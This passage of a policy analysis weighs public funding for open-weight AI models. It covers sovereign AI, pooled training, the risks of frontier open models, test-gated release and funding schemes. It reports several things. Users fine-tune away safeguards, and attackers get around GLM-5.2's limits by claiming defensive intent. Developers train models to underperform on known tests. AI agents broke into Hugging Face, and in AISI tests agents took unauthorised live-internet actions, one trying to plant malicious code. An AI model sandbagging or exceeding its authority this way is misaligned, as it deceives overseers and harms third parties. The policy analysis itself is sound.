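Singapore's switch is close to what the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, recommends to countries generally. The institute's *Open Source* (2026) argues that a middle power that trains its own large model from scratch is usually wasting public money. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of computing, scarce engineers and continuous research. A government-led model would almost certainly fall behind within months, and the money spent on it would be unavailable for datasets, software or local companies. The country would still depend on foreign chips and cloud services.

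The institute wants governments to start with an existing open model and adapt it to local languages and public services. Ukraine, whose acting digital minister wrote the paper's foreword, is doing this by fine-tuning Google's open-weight Gemma. The institute doesn't expect the adapted model itself to be very valuable. It cares more about the people who learn to adapt, test and run models, because they can do the same with a better model when one appears. It also wants governments to add to what everyone can use by publishing good datasets, maintaining open software and writing shared tests for fields such as health.

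The argument about cost is convincing for a single country. Kerry counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 "sovereign" AI projects, and if many of them train similar models from scratch, they are paying repeatedly for the same work. A health ministry that needs discharge letters in Bulgarian would do better to spend its money on Bulgarian medical records and doctors to check the results than on training its own model.

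Adaptation's weak point is its dependence on a steady supply of open models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, counts six national projects built wholly or partly on Mistral's models, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones. It also expresses concern that Meta would stop publishing its best models. Meta did release Muse Spark Open in October, but the governments that relied on Meta had no say in the decision. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, the German researcher Matthias Hein warns against counting on commercial companies to keep publishing weights and says Europe needs several providers of its own.

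The institute also wants countries to be able to build a model from scratch "if necessary". Engineers learn much of that skill by doing large training runs, and a country that only fine-tunes existing models will have few people who have done one.

### Training one model together

Supporters of pooled training argue that since most countries can't afford a large model alone, they should share one. The expensive first stage of training, which gives a model its general knowledge, is much the same for every country. Twenty governments could pay for it once, publish the resulting model, and each fine-tune a copy for its own languages and laws. Nobody, including those governments, could then withdraw the model. It would also provide the starting point that the Tony Blair Institute assumes in its plan.

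The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that such a group would have enough talent and data. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count is generous because it includes people who left for California long ago and may not want to come back. The data argument is stronger because most of the text used to train leading models is already public, and the partners could add specialised material and share the cost of cleaning it.

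The usual precedent for such a project is Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments created together to compete with Boeing. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* argues that no middle power can compete alone because of economies of scale in data, computing and talent. It proposes an international laboratory with public and private funding and open infrastructure. The comparison makes the idea look somewhat better than it is, because Airbus sells its aircraft and a successful design stays in production for decades, while an open model earns little and may be out of date within a year. The partners would have to keep paying for new versions and agree quickly on who does what.

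No joint model is near the frontier yet, but there are early plans for one. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, brought about 30 people to Paris in May to plan such a model, and its *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes an initial technical design. OpenEuroLLM is further along, but its total budget is less than €40 million, and the Tony Blair Institute puts the cost of a leading model in the billions.

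Whether pooled training is worth the money depends on how good the shared model has to be. The AI Alliance holds that "there is no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance". If so, the partners need a budget like OpenAI's and will probably fail. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Mythos, and proposes securing access to American ones through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats. But June's order overrode ordinary customer contracts, so access would depend mostly on the threats.

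Sandra Wachter, also at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models and questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost. This version of the idea is more promising, because a shared model that can draft letters, translate and answer questions about benefits would keep public services running through a cutoff, even if it were a year behind. Governments could keep buying better closed models for other work. The shared model would do little for cyber defence, where being a year behind could matter a great deal.

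### Chips, hosting and software

Even a country with an excellent shared model would need somewhere to run it. Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, according to Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, cited by DW. Washington can restrict chips as well as models. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 limits sales of American AI chips to certain data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

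Losing access to new chips does damage more slowly than losing access to a hosted model. If the US government blocked chip sales to a country, the chips already installed there would keep working and the country would have perhaps a few years before it fell badly behind, whereas Anthropic's foreign users had no such notice.

Renting computers abroad brings back much of the risk that open weights remove, because a foreign cloud company can close an account on its government's orders. A ministry that keeps a copy of its model can move it to another host, if it has arranged one. Apertus reduces this risk by using hosts in several countries, although one is Amazon's cloud service in Switzerland. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Its package of June 3, 2026 aims for €422 billion of technology investment over a decade, but Nolan reports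 that the Commission had not settled where the money would come from. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

Few supporters of shared infrastructure now promise complete independence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises middle powers not to try to match the United States or China at every level, or to cut off useful partnerships.

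Dependence on the software that runs open models is the cheapest kind to reduce. By March 2026, llama.cpp, the free program behind much home and office use of these models, supported 17 kinds of hardware, but some much more actively than others. Lee and colleagues counted roughly 800 accepted changes to its code for Nvidia's chips, about 420 for Apple's and 130 for Huawei's. A government that buys a less common chip to avoid depending on Nvidia may find that new models run badly on it, or not at all, until someone adapts the software. Lee and colleagues recommend sustained public funding for this kind of software. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which already pays people to maintain widely used but neglected open software, could start with the code for chips that Nvidia doesn't make.

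## The case against public support for the most capable open models

People who oppose public support for the most capable open models mostly have nothing against sharing AI in general. They worry about one kind of model, which could help someone bring down a power grid or spread a deadly virus, and which nobody could take back. In its strongest form, their argument runs as follows:

1. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can undo the release.
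2. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, and nobody can monitor what they do next.
3. Some models will be able to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons on a scale that defenders can't match.
4. Public money for the most capable open models would bring nearer the day when anyone can download such a model.
5. A state should not pay to bring that day nearer.

A government that accepts all five premises should not fund open models near the frontier, though it can still fund less capable ones. Few people would reject the fifth outright, so most of the dispute is about the third and fourth.

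### What irreversibility adds

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the filter it added after the June jailbreak would have worked only for people who chose to install it, and attackers would have left it out.

Because an open release cannot be undone, a government has a reason to wait even when the release looks worthwhile on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open model would bring $10 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of a hidden ability that does $500 billion of damage. Publishing it now is worth $5 billion on average. Testing it for a year first costs $3 billion of the benefits. But if the tests reliably find the dangerous ability, so that the government can withhold the model, waiting is worth 99% of $7 billion, or about $6.9 billion.

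Economists call this gain from keeping a choice open "option value". It exists only if the government learns something while it waits. If a year of testing could not detect the ability, the government would lose $3 billion and still face the same risk.

The danger from a published model can also shrink with time. A model that finds flaws in today's software becomes less useful to attackers as companies fix them. Help with making a pathogen, however, stays useful until a good defence exists. Governments can restrict sales of the chips that the largest models need. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of the weights, but only "at the right chokepoints".

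### From removable safeguards to large-scale harm

There is good evidence that users can remove safeguards from open models. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explained that users can delete the code that imposes safety conditions or fine-tune away the model's safety training. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* adds that many developers of open models include few safeguards in the first place.

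Sometimes attackers don't need to alter the model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that after Zhipu released GLM-5.2, hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easy it was to get around its limits. Some found they only had to tell the model they wanted to protect their company from attacks. Similar tricks can work on closed models, but OpenAI can detect and ban a customer who uses ChatGPT for hacking, while nobody can see what a criminal does with a private copy of GLM-5.2. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an essay on biosecurity, lists monitoring first among the safety advantages of closed models. Researchers are still trying to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

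The claim about large-scale harm is less certain. A security consultant told Axios that much of the AI-made malware in circulation isn't "that good right now" and that few attackers have the skill to use AI on a massive scale. Defenders can use open models too, as Hugging Face did after the July break-in.

The argument is stronger for biology. In a statement on Anthropic's website dated July 27, 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that capable models might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. He presents this as a worry for testers to investigate and doesn't claim that anyone has shown it.

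So far, the evidence is mostly that experts can't rule the danger out. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* reports that Anthropic couldn't rule out that one of its earlier models would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), the risk teams at UK AISI and CAISI now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. This justifies testing models carefully, but it doesn't establish how much danger one more open model would add.

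Whether public money makes dangerous open models arrive sooner depends on which models it supports. A subsidy for an American model that trails the best Chinese open models would probably give attackers nothing new. But Hedlin's proposed purchase commitment for frontier models might make available abilities that no open model yet has. The argument against public support applies fully only to programmes that seek to advance open models beyond the current best.

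### Who makes the argument

Amodei comes close to stating the first two premises in his July statement. He writes that open models may carry a higher risk because it is hard to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and because "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". But he doesn't mention subsidies, and he would use tests to determine which models are too dangerous. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares AI models to aircraft and proposes mandatory third-party testing above a threshold of computing power, with government authority to block models that present unacceptable risks.

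Amodei's later essays are about slowing AI development as a whole. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and speed, and that democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments. None of these steps singles out open models. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that misuse "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place". That describes closed models reasonably well, but misuse of an open model also depends on whether the user removes the safeguards.

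Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because it sells closed models and cheap open ones compete with them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the company was winning the AI race in September and preparing to go public. It was also the most prominent company not to sign the industry's July letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei responds that a ban would protect American companies from competition, but says "that has never been my goal".

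A better way to judge his proposals is to look at whom they would burden. Mandatory testing would burden Anthropic as well as its competitors, though a large company can afford it more easily. Tighter limits on chip sales to China and on large-scale distillation would mainly hurt Anthropic's rivals, so a government should look for independent evidence before adopting those limits.

Bengio, who has no closed model to sell, is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit. LawZero had raised about $35 million in donations by April and hoped for government money, according to notes on an interview by Robert Wiblin. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, on September 23, he said that "no company and no country" should develop AI that could cause large-scale harm. He favours licensing frontier AI and requiring developers to prove to independent experts that a system is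 safe to train and to deploy. Under such a rule, regulators would stop a dangerous model before anyone had to decide whether to subsidise its release.

In his talk, Bengio also said that open models speed up safety research, including his own group's, and help to share power. He objects to open models with dangerous capabilities, because "it is impossible to prevent bad actors from using them".

### Refusing to fund and banning

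A government needs much less evidence to refuse funding than to impose a ban. Finance ministries routinely turn down requests without proving that the project would do harm. A ban takes away a freedom developers now have, requires a legal definition of a model too dangerous to publish, and has to be enforceable. In 2024 NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but that finding doesn't show that governments should fund them.

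Refusing public money has a limited effect, because Meta and Nvidia publish open models without subsidies, and those models can't be recalled either. The refusal makes most sense for a government that finds the danger plausible but can't yet demonstrate it. A government that is sure the next open model could help kill a million people should consider a funding refusal far too weak, while one that is sure it couldn't has no reason on these grounds to refuse.

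Proposed bans also differ in what they would prohibit. In a July statement, Anthropic opposed banning US companies from using Chinese open models, because bad actors "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ban on publishing the weights would be more relevant to the danger. China's Commerce Ministry has discussed options as strict as that with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

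The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further by pausing advanced AI development, whether or not the developer intended to publish the model. Hedlin mentions predictions that open-weight models will be banned "before too long", though the people making them may not support a ban.

Some also propose releasing models in tiers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that developers and governments share no standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, published in Transformer, researchers at the Centre for Future Generations propose that assessors ask whether a model at a given level of ability is safe to release under current conditions, and what extra safeguards it needs.

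### What governments could still pay for

A government could accept this view and still run a large open-model programme. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and Apertus, Sea-Lion and a small model that drafts Bulgarian discharge letters would all seem to qualify. Small models account for most downloads, so a government could meet much of the demand without supporting frontier models. It would still have to assess what each model can do, because a small model trained specifically on virology could be more dangerous than a much larger general one.

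Vetted access is the main substitute for open release for foreign researchers who need the strongest models. The developer checks the researchers' identities and plans, gives them an account with fewer safeguards, keeps records, and closes the account if their activity looks suspicious. Anthropic already does something like this with Mythos 5. With similar access, a hospital security team in Brazil could use a leading hacking model to test its own network without giving the gangs that attack hospitals access to it too. Developers could also let approved researchers fine-tune a copy of a model or study its internal workings, with the copy kept on the developers' machines.

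This would replace much of what researchers get from open weights, but not everything. Researchers can't keep a model after its developer retires it, and colleagues without an account can't repeat their experiments. LawZero plans to fine-tune existing open-weight models in one of its two lines of experiments, which requires more control over the model than closed developers usually offer.

Vetted access also does little to help a country that wants a model nobody can switch off. The June order covered every foreigner, so Anthropic's vetting gave a researcher in London no protection. The companies also currently do the vetting themselves. *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026) reported in April that Bengio objected to private firms making such decisions.

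A government offering vetted access in place of open models would have to make that access more dependable. It could agree with its allies on who qualifies, have a public body hear appeals, and promise not to cut off approved users without notice. Even then, vetting would suit a few thousand researchers far better than all the insurers and clinics that might want to adapt a model.

The objection to funding the most capable open models does not apply to funding outside testing, since a government can pay people to examine models without paying for their release. Amodei's June proposal names four areas to test: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A government could also fund vaccines and software repair, which would make attackers less likely to get ahead of defenders.

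### Closed models fail too

Critics reply that closed models also leak, misbehave and give a few companies too much power. The incident that most alarms Amodei, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, involved closed models. He warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of such agents might take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

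danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that the urgent danger is AI improving itself inside the leading laboratories, whose private models are far ahead of open ones. The author, who works for a company that serves open models, would stop frontier development and sees no need to ban open weights. Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, would instead make companies publish the weights of every model they offer to the public, in order to slow the race. Companies would presumably earn less from each model and have less to spend on the next. But Gold's rule exempts internal models, so companies could keep their strongest ones private, while any dangerous model they did offer to the public would be beyond recall.

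Theft can also make a closed model permanently available. A stolen copy is less dangerous than a public release unless the thief publishes it. Amodei would require developers to guard their weights.

The objection about power is harder to answer. Bengio told Wiblin that a small group using AI to seize power is probably even more likely than loss of control. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) distinguishes the danger of strong actors concentrating power from the danger of weak actors causing chaos. Publishing a very capable model could reduce the first danger while increasing the second. Bengio would rather have a coalition of countries develop advanced AI and share the benefits.

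All this is a good reason to regulate closed developers, but a poor reason to pay for a dangerous open model. It does show that opponents of such funding need to be consistent. By Amodei's own account, distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, and many of the companies that use it publish their weights. A government that refuses to fund open models but spends billions on closed ones may still help bring about dangerous open models, only more slowly.

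### Other countries may publish anyway

If the United States holds back, Chinese developers may supply the world's open models on their own. Zhipu's founder has said the company will probably have an open model that rivals Fable before the end of 2026, according to Axios. Hedlin argues that American restraint would make the world less safe, because the United States has the researchers and computing power to develop better safeguards and could share them with China, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Hedlin also argues that China might see joint rules as a pretext for holding back Chinese companies if Washington proposed them without having any frontier open models of its own.

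Ordinary users might well prefer a safer American model, as Hedlin suggests, but a criminal would pick the less protected one. A safer American model therefore wouldn't reduce this danger unless it also changed what Chinese developers release. Sharing safeguard methods might do that, but a government could begin by funding research on safeguards in smaller models, though the results might not carry over to the largest ones.

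Beijing has its own reasons to limit open releases. CNAS notes that as Chinese models approach the frontier, releasing them openly risks spreading powerful capabilities beyond the government's control. But Chinese companies are still releasing leading models openly, so it would be rash to assume that China will soon restrict them.

Anthropic wants to counter Chinese competition with tighter chip controls, less distillation and faster adoption of AI from democracies. These measures might slow Chinese developers, but they would also benefit Anthropic commercially, and they wouldn't remove the open models already in circulation. Amodei also wants global safety testing and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because it faces the same threat. CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* argues that rivals can share an interest in preventing a catastrophe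 without trusting each other.

Most countries don't face this choice, because they couldn't afford a frontier model on their own. Switzerland could decline to fund one without giving any competitor an advantage, and it could keep developing Apertus.

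## The case for tying support to independent test results

A government can pay for an open model and still keep it from the public until outside testers have examined it. Supporters of this middle view agree that open models are useful and that nobody can recall one after release. They would judge the danger of each model separately, making both release and payment depend on its test results. This condition could be added to the criteria in Hedlin's purchase commitment.

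### The American report of 2024

The idea draws on NTIA's report of July 30, 2024. President Joe Biden had given the Commerce Department until that month to recommend how to handle open models, according to Fortune (2024).

NTIA's *Policy Approaches* compares three options. The government could restrict the weights of some models, monitor the field and build the capacity to respond, or accept open release and perhaps subsidise it. NTIA chose monitoring because it thought restrictions would slow safety research and might drive talent and investment abroad, while a hands-off policy would make it harder for officials to understand the risks.

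Monitoring meant collecting evidence, evaluating it, and acting only if the evidence justified it. For each risk, NTIA wanted officials to write down warning signs in advance, with a threshold for each and a set of possible responses. For hacking, the warning sign might be the share of simulated company networks that a model can break into. The threshold might be half, and the response might be a delay while software companies fix their products.

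Testing the best closed models would give early warning of what open models may later be able to do, because closed models usually reach a new ability first. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway". If the runway is about six months, officials who learn in March that a closed model can break into hospital networks have until roughly September to prepare for open models that can do the same. The United States already runs tests of this kind. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI would evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, as well as models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

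NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models to test before their developers publish the weights. But it didn't propose tying public money to the results, and it admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks. The procedure is still useful, although NTIA's reading of the evidence is more than two years old and predates models like Mythos 5.

### How a gate would work

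A gate for publicly funded models could have four steps:

1. Before training starts, the government and the developer agree on which abilities would be too dangerous to publish, how testers will measure them, and what result would block release. They put this in the contract, so neither side can move the line later.
2. Outside testers examine the finished model as the developer plans to publish it. Then they attack it by fine-tuning away its safeguards and connecting it to hacking tools. Criminals could do the same, so the result after modification is the one that counts.
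3. The testers do the same to the best models that anyone can already download. The difference between the results is an estimate of the marginal risk.
4. The government decides whether to release the model, delay it, release a reduced version or refuse, and publishes its reasons.

Delay suits a model that is good at finding software flaws, because software companies could use it privately for three months and repair the flaws it finds. A reduced version makes sense when the danger is confined to one field and the developer can remove the model's knowledge of that field. Refusal is for dangers that neither delay nor a reduced version would fix. A developer could also offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights only if no serious harm appears, as Anthony Barrett suggested in a comment to NTIA.

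Suppose a government has promised a startup $400 million for an open model called Heron. The contract names two dangers: breaking into hospital networks and helping people with little training grow a dangerous virus. The testers use simulated networks for the first, and laboratory problems involving a harmless virus for the second. Heron fails if, after modification, it beats the best public model by more than 10 points on either test. The invented results are:

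| Test | Heron as planned for release | Heron after modification | Best public model after modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks broken into, out of 100 | 3 | 46 | 41 |
| Laboratory problems solved, out of 100 | 8 | 62 | 35 |

Heron looks harmless in the first column because it refuses nearly every request. After modification, it is slightly better at hacking than the best public model, but the gap of 5 in 100 is within the limit and could easily be chance. Its lead of 27 on the laboratory problems is far over the limit, so the government blocks the release.

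The startup spends four months retraining Heron without virology papers. The testers repeat both tests, and the modified model solves 38 laboratory problems, only 3 more than the public model. The government lets the startup publish this version, assuming that nobody can cheaply put the missing knowledge back. Honest virologists get a worse model than they might have had, though some could apply for vetted access to the original.

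The payment terms affect how honest everyone will be. If the startup gets its $400 million only on publication, a failed test could bankrupt it, so it has a strong incentive to hide bad results. The government could instead pay $300 million for a finished model that has gone through the tests and $100 million when the weights are released. Ministers would then sometimes have to defend spending $300 million on a model that the public isn't allowed to download.

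The tests can also be dangerous, because testers deliberately create the kind of model they are worried about. In August, UK AISI disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). One agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. Testers who remove the safeguards from an unreleased model should keep it on machines with no outside connection and guard the modified weights at least as carefully as the developer guards the originals.

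### The American review framework, and who is exempt

The United States set up a review of advanced AI models in 2026 that makes no distinction between open and closed models. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. The order tells agencies to create classified tests of hacking ability and puts the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing.

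That distinction appeared in the framework that officials showed to companies on August 4. They did not publish it, so what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported these terms:

- A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two.
- Nothing in the framework restricts open models once developers have released them.
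- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on staff access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge.

The White House gave no reason for the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two: a safety review would be "pretty toothless" because users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the administration probably wants American companies to publish more open models to compete with China's. The second is more plausible. On the day of the meetings, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". The first is a poor reason for an exemption, because the review is meant to measure what a model can do, and officials need to know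 that even more when users can remove the safeguards.

Closed developers may have less choice than the word "voluntary" implies. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then waited until July for approval to release it widely. If this is licensing in practice, the United States has stricter rules for closed models than for open ones, which it doesn't review, even though developers can patch or withdraw only the closed models after release.

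The exemption may not last. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported on August 13 that the White House was preparing to cover open models once they reached the frontier. But according to Conner, it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered. So outsiders couldn't tell whether it would apply to an American open model as strong as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

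Even if the American review included open models, it would fall well short of a test that models must pass to receive public support. It concentrates on hacking, it has no published rule for what happens after a bad result, and no public money depends on it.

### What users build after the tests

Testers might have six weeks with Heron, but its users will have years to connect it to better tools and fine-tune it with methods that nobody has invented yet. A pass therefore shows only what skilled people could get the model to do when it was tested.

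Testers can allow for some of this by retesting old models. If a model broke into 30 of the 100 networks when it came out and breaks into 40 a year later with newer tools, they can estimate how much ability users add after release and lower the limit for the next model to match. Testers can also learn from what people build with closed models. By the time an open model is tested, people will usually have spent months building things with closed models of similar ability, and testers can copy the most worrying of those things.

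Closed chatbots may, however, give little warning about the dangers of specialised models. NTIA noted that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of weights, far fewer than a large language model. A safety margin also can't cover a method that nobody foresaw. For hacking, a government might reasonably accept the remaining chance of a mistake, since companies can repair software. For a pandemic, it might set the limit so low that hardly any capable model passes, which would almost amount to refusing to fund them.

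### Gaming the thresholds

Any limit gives a developer a reason to end up just below it, and limits on size are especially easy to get around. The Biden administration defined models of concern partly as those with at least "tens of billions" of weights. Meta then released a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights that beat the earlier 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several tests. A gate should therefore measure abilities and use size only to pick out models worth a closer look.

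Developers can game ability tests too. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to do badly on them. Testers should be able to recover some of the hidden ability by fine-tuning the model. Keeping the questions secret makes such training harder, so the Trump administration has a good argument for classifying its hacking tests.

The White House has a much weaker argument for hiding the rest of the framework than for hiding the tests. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but "no good reason to hide how the program works". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. If the framework later covers them, they will have had less time to prepare than OpenAI or Google.

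Officials may also be tempted to cheat. A minister who has announced a national model will want it to pass, and the Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a favoured competitor's. Publishing the limits and the reasons for each decision would make such favouritism harder to hide. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan (2026) reports. Developers should also be able to appeal to someone who didn't fund the model.

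### Developers who take no public money

The testing condition in Heron's contract doesn't apply to Moonshot, or to Meta when it publishes a model at its own expense. NTIA conceded in 2024 that if other countries with capable developers don't restrict open weights, the risks will remain whatever the United States does. The White House's review has the same weakness because it depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with Washington. A source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

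A test requirement for every developer would reach further than a condition on funding, but it would be much harder to set up. In the United States, it would need an existing legal power or a new law from Congress, as Just Security explains. People who consider publishing weights a form of free speech would probably sue, and industry would probably oppose it. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on December 2 that the Business Software Alliance was already lobbying Congress on the issue. A condition on funding mainly needs the developer's signature. However, a developer that expects to fail can refuse the money, so the condition will tend to attract careful companies unless the payment is large.

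Comparing Heron with public models avoids penalising the funded developer when a rival has already published the same ability and holding Heron back would protect almost nobody. But the comparison also lets the limit rise over time. If every new model is allowed to break into 10 more networks than the best public one, five releases in a row could raise the score from 41 to 91 without any of them failing. The government could add a fixed ceiling of, say, 60 networks, but it would then have to decide whether to keep blocking its own developer's model after a Chinese company had published one that scored 70.

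A testing requirement covers more developers if more funders adopt it. Governments that train a model together could write the same tests into their agreement, and a country buying an open model for its hospitals could ask for the results even if it hadn't funded the training.

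## What public money can buy

A government that wants more open models must decide what to pay for and when, whether or not it requires the models to pass a test. If it pays in advance, taxpayers bear the loss when a model turns out badly. If it promises to pay only for a finished model, the developer and its investors bear that loss, and they will want a larger payment in return. A few instruments need hardly any public money because the government offers a legal privilege or encourages companies to trade with one another.

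### Grants of computing time

In the simplest scheme, researchers and startups apply for hours on a public supercomputer, or for credit with a cloud company, and a panel decides who gets them. The government bears nearly all the risk, since it can't get the hours back if a training run fails.

These schemes often fail by dividing computing time among too many applicants. A panel with 10 million GPU-hours can give 50,000 each to 200 teams, which may produce 200 useful studies but no leading model. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, which launched the ATOM Project campaign in August 2025, called instead for at least one American lab with 10,000 or more of the best chips, and for results within 6 to 12 months.

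One American grant does concentrate its money in a single project. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation gave $75 million to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes the Olmo models, and Nvidia added $77 million. The award pays for new hardware and supports teams at four universities (Ai2, 2025). Peddie reports that the project runs for five years and that Ai2 will publish training data along with the weights. The combined funding is about $30 million a year, which is generous for academic research but small for a company trying to lead the field.

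Olmo 3, an early release after the award, came out in November 2025 with up to 32 billion weights. The institute had presumably done most of that work before any new machines arrived, so the model is little evidence of what the grant achieved. It is also about a sixteenth the size of Reflection's Beam. The grant is better suited to giving scientists models they can study completely than to winning users from Qwen.

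### Genesis-Science-1

A government can also commission a model by choosing a developer, describing what it wants, and contributing money, data or staff. The Department of Energy (2026) is doing this with Arcee AI, a startup in San Francisco. The two announced their model, Genesis-Science-1, on July 22, and on August 7 the department launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce more such models. The initiative is part of the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

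According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), Arcee finds the computing power, prepares the data, trains the model and releases it. Scientists at the national laboratories supply data and software, choose the research tasks, design the evaluations and judge the results. Universities, companies and nonprofits can also offer material, and they keep ownership of it.

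The laboratories' contribution is valuable because little of it is on the public web. A laboratory might provide an old Fortran program, contradictory logs from a half-finished simulation, and a record of what went wrong. The model will practise on such cases. According to the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*, to succeed it must take a piece of work from plan to report, recover when a tool fails, and leave a record that another researcher can check.

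The announcements don't mention any payment to Arcee. If the model fails, Arcee loses the money it spent on computing and the department loses its scientists' time. This arrangement costs taxpayers little, but it presumably gives the department little influence over a partner that falls behind or changes its plans.

In July, Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) promised a model of about a trillion weights, with an open release "later this year". The release will include the weights, a technical report, and some of the practice environments and demonstrations. Neither partner has named a licence. Data Phoenix reported that Arcee released its earlier model, Trinity Large, under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use and sell the model, but that does not commit Arcee to the same licence this time. The partners have also not promised to publish all the training data, and contributors' terms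 may prevent it, so Genesis-Science-1 will probably be open-weight but not fully open.

Progress since August is hard to see from outside. Before the first application deadline of August 14, the Department of Energy (2026) listed Arcee as the only partner and invited others to join. The first contributors had to deliver data by August 28 and practice tasks by September 14. The department expected new application deadlines every three months, so material from later rounds will probably go into later models. There is no sign yet of a release, with less than four weeks of the year left.

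The wider Genesis Mission has kept growing, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counted 297 projects by October 8. These awards are separate from the work on Genesis-Science-1. In November, Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) reported that Darío Gil, who runs the mission, disputed reports that the department was diverting other research funds to it. The dispute matters for any commissioned model because a science agency with a fixed budget must give up something else to fund one.

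FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models* quotes Gil calling the model "answerable to the scientists" of the national laboratories. The laboratories are well qualified to judge the model's science. But the published plans include no test of whether it could help someone make a weapon, even though the department lists biology among the intended fields. The department reviews its own material before handing it over, which should keep out some dangerous data. It could also test the finished model, since some of its laboratories know more about weapons than almost anyone.

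The department has a different arrangement with Reflection. In May, Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* reported that the startup would supply models to the 17 national laboratories and use the department's computers as part of the mission's research. Reflection had not yet published a frontier model, so the department was taking a risk on the company. The release of Beam in October partly justified that risk.

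### What an open model costs

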